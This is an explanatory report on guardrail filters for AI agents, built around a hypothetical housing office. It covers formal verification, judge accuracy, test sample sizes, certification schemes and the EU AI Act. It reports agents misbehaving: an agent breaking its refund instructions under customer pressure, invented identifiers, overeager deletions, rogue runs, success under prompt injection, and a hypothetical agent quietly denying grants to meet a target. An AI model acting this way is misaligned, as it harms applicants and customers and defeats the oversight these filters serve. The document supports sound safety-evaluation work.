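Arkin's rules came from international law and military orders. GenEth, a system that Dennis and Fisher describe, learns its principle from professional ethicists' decisions about particular cases. Users and developers write AgentSpec's rules, or a language model generates them and the user then approves them. Batzorig and colleagues assume somebody has already supplied the norms, but acknowledge that in practice people may dispute them or leave them unstated.

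A rule that everyone agrees on can still be mistranslated into code. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a test in which GPT-4o translated plain-language descriptions of tasks into a formal planning language. 96.1% of the translations were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% had the correct meaning. The best model trained for the purpose got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. The test used planning problems rather than ethical rules, and newer models may do better, but the same kind of mistake could have led to the family losing its home. If "proof of current income" had been translated as "the income field is not empty", last year's tax record would have satisfied it, and the filter would have allowed the refusal while appearing to enforce the rule.

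Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules. The model's rules kept a self-driving car within the law in five of eight scenarios, while rules written by human experts did so in all eight. Whoever approves a machine-written rule therefore needs to test it, including on cases designed to break it.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose the office must decide every application within ten days, and on the tenth day the mother still hasn't sent a payslip. One rule forbids refusing her without proof of income, another forbids paying her without it, and the deadline forbids waiting. A filter that vetoes every breach would block all three options, so it needs a way to rank them.

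ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft that Dennis and Fisher describe, orders plans by the principles they violate, and accepts a violation only if every other available plan is worse. Dennis and colleagues' version of the consequence engine ranks those affected, keeping only the actions that are best for humans and considering the robot only when choosing among those. A strict ranking like this prevents any benefit to the robot from outweighing any harm to a person, whereas a system that uses weights, such as the mechanical conscience, can allow enough small advantages to outweigh a serious breach.

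*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) discusses a smart home in which several stakeholders each supply norms. When the norms clash, a program weighs the arguments for and against each option, looks for an agreement and explains the result. Their own framework, LogiKEy, lets designers compare different logics for reasoning about norms. It covers norms that apply after someone has broken another norm, with European data protection law as a test case. A housing office would need such a norm if its agent had already copied tax records when the applicant withdrew her consent.

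The choice between a strict ranking and numerical weights is partly political. A city council can debate whether avoiding an eviction matters more than avoiding an overpayment, and can answer to voters for its ranking. Few councillors could say whether a weight of 2 or 3 matches their view, so an engineer at the provider may end up choosing the number. A strict ranking is cruder, but it makes it easier to see who made each decision.

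### Harmful series of acceptable actions

A filter that judges one action at a time can approve every action in a harmful series. If the cap is $5,000 per payment, an agent can send $4,900 to the same landlord ten times. Each of the repeated requests for documents over mismatched addresses would also pass. An agent that chooses more of its own steps has more ways to produce such a series, whether or not anyone intends it.

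Batzorig and colleagues try to address this by keeping a running total of past breaches, called "mechanical guilt". The designer can choose to make later breaches count for less. The total helps spot an agent that commits many small breaches, but it doesn't help with the document requests because each one scores zero, so the total stays at zero however many there are. The filter needs a norm that applies to the whole series of actions, such as a cap on total payments to one landlord or a limit on the number of applications abandoned by families who have recently moved.

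In their own simulation, four agents crossed a shared space towards separate goals and came too close to one another in 18.7% of time steps. A filter that applied only each agent's individual norms reduced this only slightly, to 17.9%. When the filter also had norms about the distance between pairs of agents, near-collisions fell to 3.1% of time steps, but the share of completed tasks fell from 96.4% to 92.2%.

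Another approach is to predict violations before they happen. ProbGuard, one of the systems that Dantas and colleagues review, learns from past runs how likely one state is to lead to another, and warns when the estimated chance of a later violation gets too high. With household agents, it cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept task completion at 80.4%. It needs earlier runs from the same setting, which a new deployment won't have.

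### Filtering people's instructions and overrides

The housing office's filter checked only the agent. When the officer released the blocked refusal, the file still held no proof of current income, but no rule applied to her. Filters commonly work this way. In AgentSpec, if the response to a broken rule is to ask the user, the action goes ahead once the user approves it.

The main argument for checking every decision, whether a person or an agent makes it, is that the harm is the same. A family wrongly refused help loses its home whether an officer or an agent refused it. A caseworker who looks up tax records by hand after the applicant has withdrawn consent breaks the same rule as the agent would. And if the filter binds only the agent, people in a hurry can bypass its rules.

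The main argument against a filter that nobody can override is that filters make mistakes, and people need a way to correct them. In a test of AgentSpec on risky programming tasks, its rules flagged 333 programs. Wang and colleagues inspected them and let 58, about one in six, through as harmless. An officer may also know something that is not in the file, perhaps because she has just phoned the employer. Without overrides, whoever wrote the filter's rules would in effect decide cases they had never seen.

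For exact rules, the office could meet both concerns by having the filter also check the override. The officer could release the refusal only after adding a recent income document or getting a second officer to sign a written reason. She could still correct the filter, but could no longer issue a refusal through haste alone. Where applying the norm requires judgment, it would be better for the filter to flag the possible problem and leave the decision to her, since its error rate may well be higher than hers.

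Dennis and Fisher describe a precedent for a gentler filter on human conduct, a later version of Arkin's governor that monitors a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver. The disease often takes away control of the facial muscles, so the caregiver can miss what the patient feels and their relationship can suffer. When the governor detects signs of strain, such as raised voices, it responds with a remark or a gesture but doesn't block any action.

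Checking the action that an instruction leads to is often enough, but sometimes the instruction itself needs checking. In one of Kamath and colleagues' tests, a customer demanded a refund to a different payment account and threatened to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, against its instructions, but Agent-C's refund rule blocked the refund with no need to assess the customer's motives. But suppose a manager tells the housing agent to cut grants by a fifth this month. The agent might meet the target by choosing the stricter reading in every doubtful case, and each refusal could pass the filter. Only a check on the instruction would catch this before the first family was affected. Such checks become more valuable as autonomy increases, because each instruction then leads to more actions that nobody reviews.

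### What current filters gain and what they cost

The table compares agents with and without a filter. "Within policy" means that the agent finished the task without breaking a rule.

| Filter and setting | Safety, without → with filter | Tasks completed, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot (Wang and colleagues) | Hazardous tasks carried out: up to 79%, depending on the hazard → 0% | Safe tasks: 58.6% → 54.3% |
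| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Kamath and colleagues) | Compliance: 77.4% → 100% | Within policy: 71.8% → 75.2% |
| Agent-C, GPT-5 (Kamath and colleagues) | Compliance: 83.7% → 100% | Within policy: 66.1% → 70.6% |
| Model as judge, GPT-OSS-20B, shop (Sah and colleagues) | Within policy: 0.0% → 0.6% | All tasks: 21.2% → 21.5% |
| Model as judge, GLM-4-9B, airline (Sah and colleagues) | Within policy: 0.7% → 4.7% | All tasks: 28.7% → 25.3% |

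With AgentSpec, no hazards occurred but the agent completed slightly fewer safe tasks, which is the expected trade-off. Agent-C seems to avoid this trade-off, but its success measure counts only tasks completed within policy. That figure rises when an agent follows the rules on a task it used to complete by breaking one, even if it completes no more tasks overall.

The filter's design appears to matter. Kamath and colleagues ran the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on the same shop tasks with different filters. It completed 25.5% of the tasks within policy with no filter, 9.6% with DynaGuard as judge, 37.4% with AgentSpec and 53.3% with Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, so an independent comparison would carry more weight. Still, it makes sense that an agent does better when the filter steers it to a permitted action than when the filter only blocks the proposed one.

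Sah and colleagues' judge intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking proposals, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks within policy. They did about as poorly without a filter. Across the two models and two settings, safe completion was between 0% and 2.6% without any filter and between 0% and 4.7% with the policy-reading judge. Dantas and colleagues list this result among the field's main findings as evidence that enforcement reduces safe completion, but the figures don't show a reduction. The filter's clearest drawback was extra computation, since agents with a judge used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

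The 94% figure should also be read with caution. With the judge in place, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.5% of the shop tasks, and a later audit found violations in nearly all of those completions. The judge probably didn't recognise the violation the audit found most often, invented identifiers like "John Doe", because a judge that only reads text struggles to tell where an identifier came from. When the judge did block an action, the agent usually failed to find a permitted alternative. One exception was an airline agent that tried to change a booking without identifying the passenger. After the judge blocked this, the agent asked for a passport number or an email address and postcode, and finished the task properly.

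Both models in that study are fairly small, and Sah and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones would recover differently from a block. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of the field's nine main claims as very low, generally because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow setting. They expect further studies to produce substantially different figures. A housing office would have to test its filter on its own cases to learn how often it fails.

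## What can be proved or measured about a filter

A filter that does well in tests may do badly in an office, so a certificate for one needs to be clear about what it asserts. In the housing office example, the auditing firm wrote that the filter stops every refusal of a household with children that lacks proof of current income. A reader could take that sentence to mean any of three things:

- **Correct application.** Whenever the file lists a child and no recent income document, the software blocks the refusal.
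- **Error rate.** Among the refusals that really do break the rule, the filter misses no more than a stated share.
- **Ethical rightness.** The office ought to have this rule, in this form.

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a filter applies its rule correctly. Its error rate has to be measured, because it depends on things outside the software, such as how often clerks mislabel documents. Whether the rule is right depends on what the office owes to families, which a proof can't settle because it takes the rule as given.

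### Proving that a filter applies its rules

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. One common method is model checking, in which a program checks every state the system can reach against the requirement. If a state breaks the requirement, the program outputs the steps that lead to it, so engineers can see what to fix.

Dennis and colleagues applied this method to their consequence engine, the filter that predicts how each action would affect nearby people and robots. They gave the engine four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: the human or the robot could fall into a hole or have a collision. That makes 16 sets of outcomes per action and 65,536 combinations across all four actions, and the model checker covered every one. It proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put the human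 in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action.

The proof covers only the choice between predicted outcomes and does not establish what happens to people. When Dennis and colleagues put the engine in a simulated grid with a robot, two humans and a hole, they could prove that the robot always reached its goal but not that nobody fell into the hole. One human never fell in, but the other did with a probability of about 72%, even though the engine applied its rules correctly throughout. This happened because the robot's first move took it to a far corner, and the hole was then in its way.

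Dennis and Fisher describe a similar proof for ETHAN, the system that ranks an unmanned aircraft's plans. Model checking confirmed that ETHAN always follows its ranking. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends leaving such decisions to symbolic components, which reason with explicit beliefs and rules, because engineers can verify these components directly.

A proof about a simplified model of the software may not hold for the software itself. AJPF, the checker that Dennis and colleagues used, reduces this risk by examining the agent's actual program code. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) adds that engineers could translate the proved properties into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can compare them with what they wanted. For the housing office, one such property might be "The filter never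 allows a refusal if the file lists a child and contains no income document from the last three months." A councillor could then ask why the limit is three months.

Language models that act as judges are much harder to verify. *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi et al., 2020) points out that verifying a system requires knowing both how it works and what it means for it to work safely. Nobody has defined in logic what makes a letter to a tenant threatening, and a judge's numerical weights are not rules that a checker could compare with such a definition. Engineers can still prove that the surrounding software blocks every letter the judge scores above a threshold, but they have to measure how accurately the judge scores letters.

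### Certifying a system in layers

Since different parts of a system need different evidence, Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers:

- **Reactions** are low-level responses to the environment, such as an autopilot holding a course.
- **Rules** are explicit descriptions of required behaviour, such as traffic law.
- **Principles** guide the system when rules conflict or run out. For example, a drone that is about to crash should enter a forbidden zone over empty land rather than come down on a town.

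The layers were designed for machines like aircraft and cars, but the division roughly fits the housing office too. Reading an income document belongs in the reactions layer, the rule about children belongs in the rules layer, and the choice on the tenth day, when every option breaks some rule, belongs in the principles layer. A certificate for the rules layer alone would not show whether the software reads documents correctly.

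Fisher and colleagues then compare five ways to check a system:

| Method | What it examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Every reachable state of a model or program | The result is only as accurate as the model and the stated requirement |
| Theorem proving | A logical argument that the requirement holds, which a computer checks step by step | It takes expert labour, and a failed proof may not show what is wrong |
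| Static analysis | Program code, without running it | It finds common faults but cannot tell what the programmer intended |
| Runtime verification | The system's current run | It may detect a breach only once the breach has happened |
| Testing | Selected cases | It leaves all other cases unexamined |

All five need a requirement to check against, and Fisher and colleagues want regulators to supply more of these in logical form. Regulators would have to state what the system must do, what it must never do and how much work it must handle. The workload requirement is easy to forget, but without it an air traffic control system could keep the sky free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft, and a housing filter could satisfy the auditing firm's certificate by blocking every refusal.

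For licensed jobs, Fisher and colleagues suggest using the licensing process as a source of requirements for the software that replaces people. The tests themselves may not work for software. A written exam works for people partly because they can't memorise everything, but software can store all the answers without being able to apply them. Licensing bodies also assume that applicants have common sense. An experienced caseworker would probably notice that somebody who has just lost her job isn't earning last year's salary, but a filter will catch this only if someone gives it a rule that covers the case or a judge that can recognise it.

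Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) go further in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, arguing that no single check can certify an agent because the relevant facts become available at different times. Their example is a care-home robot instructed to visit three rooms without disturbing anyone at rest. Checking its plan can establish that the plan follows those instructions, but not that room 15 is still open to visitors or that the robot will stay within a safe speed in a dim corridor. They propose a separately certified check for each stage, each guaranteeing what the next assumes.

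The guarantees are probabilities, so those for separate checks can be combined. If each of three checks holds with 99% probability, all three hold with at least 97% probability, even if their failures are related. The 97% figure depends on the three 99% estimates being accurate. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating such probabilities as an open problem, because successive steps in an agent's run affect each other and conditions change over time after launch.

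### Rules that a filter can enforce in advance

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that a filter deciding before an irreversible action can enforce a rule without interfering with acceptable conduct only if every breach of the rule happens at a definite step. It cannot enforce other rules this way, even if all its information is correct.

The rule "Send nothing after the user withdraws access" passes this test because the first message sent after the withdrawal breaks it. "Every payment is eventually confirmed" fails because a missing confirmation may still arrive, so the rule is never definitely broken. A filter must either allow payments that may never be confirmed or block some that would have been. Software that could hold each payment until its confirmation arrived would solve the problem, but only for payments that can wait.

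The housing office would run into this limit if it required an officer to eventually review every refusal. It could instead forbid the agent to issue a new refusal while an older one has waited more than seven days for review. The filter can enforce that rule, which gives the office a reason to do the overdue review but doesn't ensure that it happens.

Ray also shows that a rule language can be too expressive to analyse. If rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, and can test whether each has reached zero, no program can always tell whether a set of rules would ever block anything. Payment caps, identity checks before access and bans that apply once someone withdraws consent don't need that much power, and a program can analyse them. An office that wants proofs should use simpler rules like these wherever it can.

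### Why misses trade against false blocks

These results assume that the filter's facts are right. When a language model judges whether an action breaks a rule, it typically outputs a score, and the filter blocks actions that score at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more acceptable actions. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics to show that, for each miss rate, there is a lowest false-block rate achievable with the same information. To get below that rate without missing more violations, the office needs a better judge or more information for the judge to work with.

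Anthropic designed the automated check in Claude Code to catch "overeager" actions, such as deleting remote copies of code after misreading an instruction. According to Anthropic's test results, as reported by gu-log (2026), the check's first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of real overeager actions. Adding a second stage cut the false blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The second stage may make sense for programmers, who would soon switch off a filter that interrupted one call in twelve. A housing office might well prefer the first stage alone because it misses fewer overeager actions.

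Ray compared 23 judges by AUC, the area under the curve that plots violations caught against false blocks. AUC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen acceptable item, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858 on 132 items from AgentDojo, a public set of test tasks for agents, and larger models did not consistently do better. The items were short instructions rather than tool calls with their history, so the judges had less information than they would in use.

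Extra information can help a great deal if the judge can use it. In another test, Ray built 123 pairs of cases with the same action and text, but in one case the instruction came from the user and in the other it came from an outside source with no authority to give it. A judge that saw only the action could do no better than chance (0.5). When given the source, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised action as riskier in nearly all pairs (0.967), while one with 3 billion barely beat chance (0.561).

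AUC summarises a filter's performance across all possible thresholds, but an office has to choose one. Ray used conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from the scores of known violations. For a target miss rate δ and n known violations, it ranks their scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1) × δ, rounded down. It is a theorem that if future violations resemble the known ones, the filter will on average miss no more than δ of them. The theorem does not prove that future violations will resemble the known ones.

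With a target of 5%, all 23 judges blocked everything because the sample was too small. Ray had 35 violations and used half of them for calibration, and 18 × 0.05 is 0.9, which rounds down to position zero. The procedure can then meet its target only by blocking every action. Nineteen calibration violations would have been enough to set a threshold. With a target of 10%, one of the better judges, Google's Gemma-2-9B, missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of acceptable items.

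### How blocking changes what the agent does next

The usual way to test a filter is to collect an agent's past actions and see which ones the filter would have blocked. Ray shows that this can mislead. Two agents can behave identically until something blocks them, after which one stops and the other proposes a new violation. Records made without a filter are the same for both agents, so nobody can tell from them how much blocking each agent needs.

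The auditing firm's test on old applications has the same weakness. Suppose the filter stops the agent from refusing a family because of its income, and the agent then proposes to refuse the same family because its application is incomplete. If no rule covers incomplete applications, the refusal goes through. The auditors would not have seen this in the old files, because no filter was running when the office created them.

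Ray therefore also tested filters while an agent was working. The agent, a small open model, attempted simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions in text the agent would read. It made 949 runs without a filter and 949 matching runs with each of two filters.

| Filter | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
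| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Strict | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| Lighter | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |

The strict filter clearly reduced attacks, but it did so by blocking 78% of the agent's calls. Blocking as many at random would probably also have stopped most attacks, though it would presumably have ruined more tasks. On the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a filter, the strict filter blocked 85% of calls and cut the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter filter's effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance.

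A further set of 389 paired runs gave direct evidence that filters alter an agent's behaviour. With the strict filter, 34 attacks failed that had succeeded without it, but 5 succeeded that had failed without it, apparently because a block led the agent to act differently afterwards. With the lighter filter, 29 attacks changed from success to failure and 22 from failure to success. The agent was much weaker than current commercial ones, so the percentages may not carry over to them, but the need to test an agent with its filter switched on probably does.

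A calibrated threshold assumes ordinary violations, but an attacker who can influence the text that a judge reads can make a violation look harmless. Ray found that one such change increased misses for 8 of 11 judges. Exact rules such as payment caps were not vulnerable to it because they don't use a judge.

### How many test cases a claim needs

Suppose a filter's true miss rate is p. If the test cases are independent, the chance that it catches all n rule-breaking cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, a tester needs enough cases to push that chance down to 5%:

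(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a miss rate of 1% takes 299 cases without a miss, ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995, and ruling out 0.01% takes 29,956. By the "rule of three", the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n after n cases with no miss. If the filter misses one case, the tester needs about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000 to support the same 0.1% limit.

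Only rule-breaking cases count towards n. If 150 of the auditing firm's 2,000 old applications involved a refusal that broke the rule, and the filter caught all 150, the firm could say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 2%. A proof could support the much stronger claim "stops every refusal" for the software's logic, but not for the whole process of finding and reading documents.

Informal standards of evidence are often far weaker. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) examines the common practice of letting an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. Ten successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 25.9%. If the reviewer was rushing, the approvals may also reflect the reviewer's haste more than the agent's reliability.

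A large test set can contain less information than its size suggests. Testers often write a few templates and generate many variants of each, and a filter that catches one variant will probably catch the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is how strongly their results correlate. With ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 cases provide as much information as about 1,580 independent ones. The lowest miss rate that a test with no misses can rule out is then nearly twice as high.

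Test results also don't show how well a filter will work in real use unless the test cases resemble real ones. The 17% miss rate for Claude Code's check came from only 52 real overeager actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a separate stress test that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. In that test, the check missed 115 of 142 violations, or 81%. The two results are compatible because the first covers ordinary work and the second covers borderline cases. A certificate that gave either rate without describing the test set would mislead readers.

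Better tests can reduce the number of cases needed. Kaur imagines a skilled testing campaign that would find a fault in 90% of unsafe systems and in only 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. An ordinary test set might need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a rare fault. The two rates are hard to know because measuring them requires trying the campaign on systems already known to be unsafe or acceptable. If the campaign found faults in 90% of both kinds, finding nothing would provide no evidence about whether a system is safe.

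### What longer tasks do to the numbers

Greater autonomy usually means more actions between human checks, and a small risk at each step adds up. Suppose an office accepts at most a 1% chance that an agent gets any violation past the filter during a task. The simplest safe method is to divide that 1% evenly among the steps. For a 50-step task, the filter's miss rate can then be at most 0.02% per step, and showing that takes about 15,000 rule-breaking test cases with no misses.

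| Steps in the task | Miss rate allowed per step | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 299 |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 50 | 0.02% | about 15,000 |
| 500 | 0.002% | about 150,000 |

Just confirming the correct answers for the 50-step task would take someone 500 hours at two minutes per case. The housing office might never see 15,000 rule-breaking refusals.

The even split is pessimistic because it assumes the agent could propose a violation at every step. If the agent proposes one at only one step in ten, the filter could miss 0.2% of violations and still meet the overall limit, so the test would need only about 1,500 cases. This calculation holds only if the agent doesn't start proposing violations more often.

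Ray suggests an alternative: treating the whole task as one case. If an office ran 299 representative tasks with the filter on and no violation got through, it could claim the 1% limit directly. It would not need to collect thousands of violations, but somebody would still have to inspect all 14,950 steps to be sure none got through. The result would describe the agent and filter together, so if the agent rarely proposed a violation, the test would reveal little about whether the filter could stop one.

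False blocks accumulate over a task too. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false block in n calls as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of a false block on each call and the calls are independent. With a false-block rate of 1% per call, a filter would interrupt 14% of acceptable 15-call tasks and 39% of acceptable 50-call tasks. Lowering the threshold to meet a stricter miss target increases these percentages.

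Many of those interruptions go to people, and reviewers spend more of their time on false alarms when violations are rarer. In *StepShield* (2026), a language-model judge flagged 95.4% of the runs in which an agent went rogue and 5.6% of the other runs. Since 8.1% of the test runs were rogue, about 60% of its alerts were correct. If only 1% had been rogue, about 15% of its alerts would have been correct. A reviewer who finds that six out of seven alerts are false is likely to start releasing them quickly, as the housing officer did.

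Exact rules don't have this problem. A proof that the filter enforces a payment cap covers the five-hundredth step as well as the first, provided the payment records are right. Turning vague rules into exact ones therefore becomes more valuable as agents take on longer tasks, even if it loses some nuance. So does keeping language-model judges for decisions that people can still check.

### Whether the rules are right

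A filter's error rate depends on some ethical judgment, because somebody has to decide which test cases break the rule. This is easy for an exact rule, but two reasonable people may disagree about whether a letter breaks a rule against pressuring applicants. *Oversight Has a Capacity* used three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. A filter that agreed perfectly with the pragmatic reviewer would seem to miss many violations if it were scored against the cautious one's labels.

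Statistics from live use can't replace those labels. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter built for production use, notes that the share of actions a filter allows or blocks is not an estimate of its errors. If the housing filter blocks 5% of refusals, the director still doesn't know how many of the other 95% it should have blocked. To find out, someone would have to reread a random sample of them.

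Researchers have tried to test ethical quality more directly. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test" in which evaluators compare a machine's choice in a dilemma with what an ethicist would choose. Agreement is some evidence that the rules are sensible. But ethicists disagree with each other, and a test on selected dilemmas may miss the routine cases where most of the harm occurs. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their engine assumes somebody has already settled the ethical priorities, and Fisher and colleagues exclude the question of what makes a decision good from their framework.

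A more modest certificate would identify whose rules it used. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) take this approach to AI advice in industrial plants in *ADMITBench*. Each verdict records only whether one proposed action passed the checks in one numbered version of a plant's profile, and they warn that it does not show that the plant, the model or the profile is safe. Engineers wrote the judgments in the profile, and other engineers still have to review them. The housing office's equivalent would name the version of the rules and the council vote that adopted them. A family that thought a rule unjust would then know whom to ask about it.

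### What should end a certificate

Certificates age because the things they describe change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that a claim about a deployed system can lapse without any obvious failure, and lists triggers that include a new model, new tools, new users and new policies on authority. A change need not undo all the evidence, however. For the housing office, the effects might be as follows:

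| Change | Proof that the filter applies exact rules | Measured error rates | Case for the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of the agent's model | Still holds | Lapse, because the agent may propose different actions | Still holds |
| New tool | Lapses if the agent can use the tool without going through the filter | Lapse | Needs review, since the rules may not cover the tool |
| New groups of applicants | Still holds | Lapse, because the cases differ | Needs review |
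| New rule | Lapses for that rule and any it interacts with | Lapse | Needs a fresh argument |

A new model version is the easiest change to overlook, because the provider makes it and the office's own change procedures may miss it. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending the agent after each new version until it passes validation again, with no exceptions in the first two risk tiers. That is safe but burdensome if the provider updates the model every few weeks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests comparing each new version with the previous one, which could be less burdensome. The comparison would have to include live runs, since a new model may behave differently when blocked.

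Aviation has a stricter precedent for when old evidence still counts. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), engineers may reuse a qualified software tool without further checks only if its version, operating environment and requirements are all identical. If something has changed, what matters is whether the change affects the link between the tool's output and what the certificate was meant to establish, not the size of the change. Rewording one line of the housing agent's instructions could therefore matter more than moving the whole system to new servers.

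A certificate can also state when it stops being valid. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not covertly pursue its own goals. It recommends that such an argument justify how long it remains valid and specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it, partly because the developer keeps working to make its models more capable. The housing filter's certificate covers "every refusal", so a single rule-breaking refusal that gets past the filter should invalidate it.

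## Who certifies, and what the certificate says

The auditing firm in the housing office example chose what to test and how to word the result. Most certificates instead follow a published scheme that specifies the requirements and who checks whether they are met. Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's finding that a system complies with the applicable rules. They point out that people can hold certificates too, as members of medieval craft guilds in effect did.

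The table compares the main schemes as of December 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, CertifAIEd belongs to IEEE, a professional body for engineers, and AIUC-1 comes from a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* gives the validity period for ISO/IEC 42001, and Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* gives the one for AIUC-1.

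| Scheme | Subject | Examiner | How long the result lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's procedures for managing AI | An accredited certification body | Three years |
| CertifAIEd (accountability) | A system and the organisations responsible for it | Assessors in IEEE's programme | A limited period of unstated length |
| AIUC-1 | One or more AI agents and the controls around them | AIUC and an auditor it accredits | 12 months, with tests at least every three months |
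| EU AI Act, most listed high-risk uses | A system and its provider's quality procedures | The provider itself | Until a substantial modification |
| EU AI Act, some biometric systems | The same | An independent "notified body" | Up to four years |

### Schemes that examine procedures

In an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, the auditor first reviews the documents and design of an organisation's "AI management system" and then checks whether it works in practice, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply, so both the provider and the housing office could hold a certificate. The provider's certificate would not cover anything that happens at the office. The office's auditor would ask how it manages the risks of its agent, and might well ask about the forty blocked cases. But the audit would not measure how many rule-breaking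 refusals get past the filter or the officer.

IEEE's accountability criteria come closer. A system that could harm someone's welfare has to meet all of them, so the housing agent would too. Assessors score the evidence from 1 to 5, and 3 is the usual pass mark. One criterion covers errors, including systematic human ones, and requires test records and incident counts. Another covers human oversight and requires the organisation to reduce the harm that human intervention itself might do, a risk that arises when an officer releases a blocked refusal.

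Most of the evidence, however, consists of documents. For human oversight, an organisation submits items such as an intervention protocol, a management sign-off and a chart of who is responsible for what. The housing office could supply all of these and still give the officer forty cases a day. The criterion on "rubber stamping" concerns organisations that treat ethics as a formality. The evidence for it includes board minutes and annual reports, which would not reveal an officer approving refusals unread. Assessors may set a different measure and pass mark for each criterion, so one could insist on a measured miss rate or a limit on cases per officer, but the published criteria don't require either. IEEE states that the document is not one of its standards.

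### A scheme that tests agents

AIUC-1 dates from 2025 and has more than 50 controls, covering risks such as planted instructions and unauthorised actions. Sensiba, a firm that audits against it, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. These checks give much better evidence of how an agent behaves than a management chart does.

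It would still have been unlikely to reveal the housing office's problem, because general attacks on an agent don't measure how often a filter misses wrongful refusals of households with children. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a control for flagging high-risk outputs for human review. An audit of that control might confirm that blocked cases reach an officer, but not that she has time to read them.

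Vendors also largely set the certificate's scope. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that AIUC does not define "AI agent" and that vendors decide which agent, tools and data flows to include. He advises buyers to ask which model version the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

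The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bans some practices and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The list, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential assistance.

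The housing agent would clearly qualify as high-risk if the city were in the EU. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that processes applications for social benefits, checks them against outside databases and decides who is eligible. A system that only recommends a decision to a case handler is also high-risk, so the provider would keep its duties even if an officer confirmed every refusal.

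But high-risk status rarely requires an outside examiner. For every Annex III use except biometrics, the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control", in which the provider assesses its own system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* requires the provider to verify its quality management, examine its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and check that its design process and later monitoring match the documentation. No independent party takes part, so this is not certification in Fisher and colleagues' sense. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other uses after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

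A diligent provider would test the filter's accuracy if the filter were part of its product. The provider would have much less reason to study the officer's workload, which the housing office controls. The Act separately requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems, but no certificate covers whether they do.

Some exemptions also depend on human review, which nobody has to test. According to the European Commission, a tool that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits can be exempt from the high-risk duties, partly because the case handler must review the relevant information before deciding. A case handler with three minutes per case may read only the summary.

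The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | Parts of the AI Act that apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies, general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
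| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
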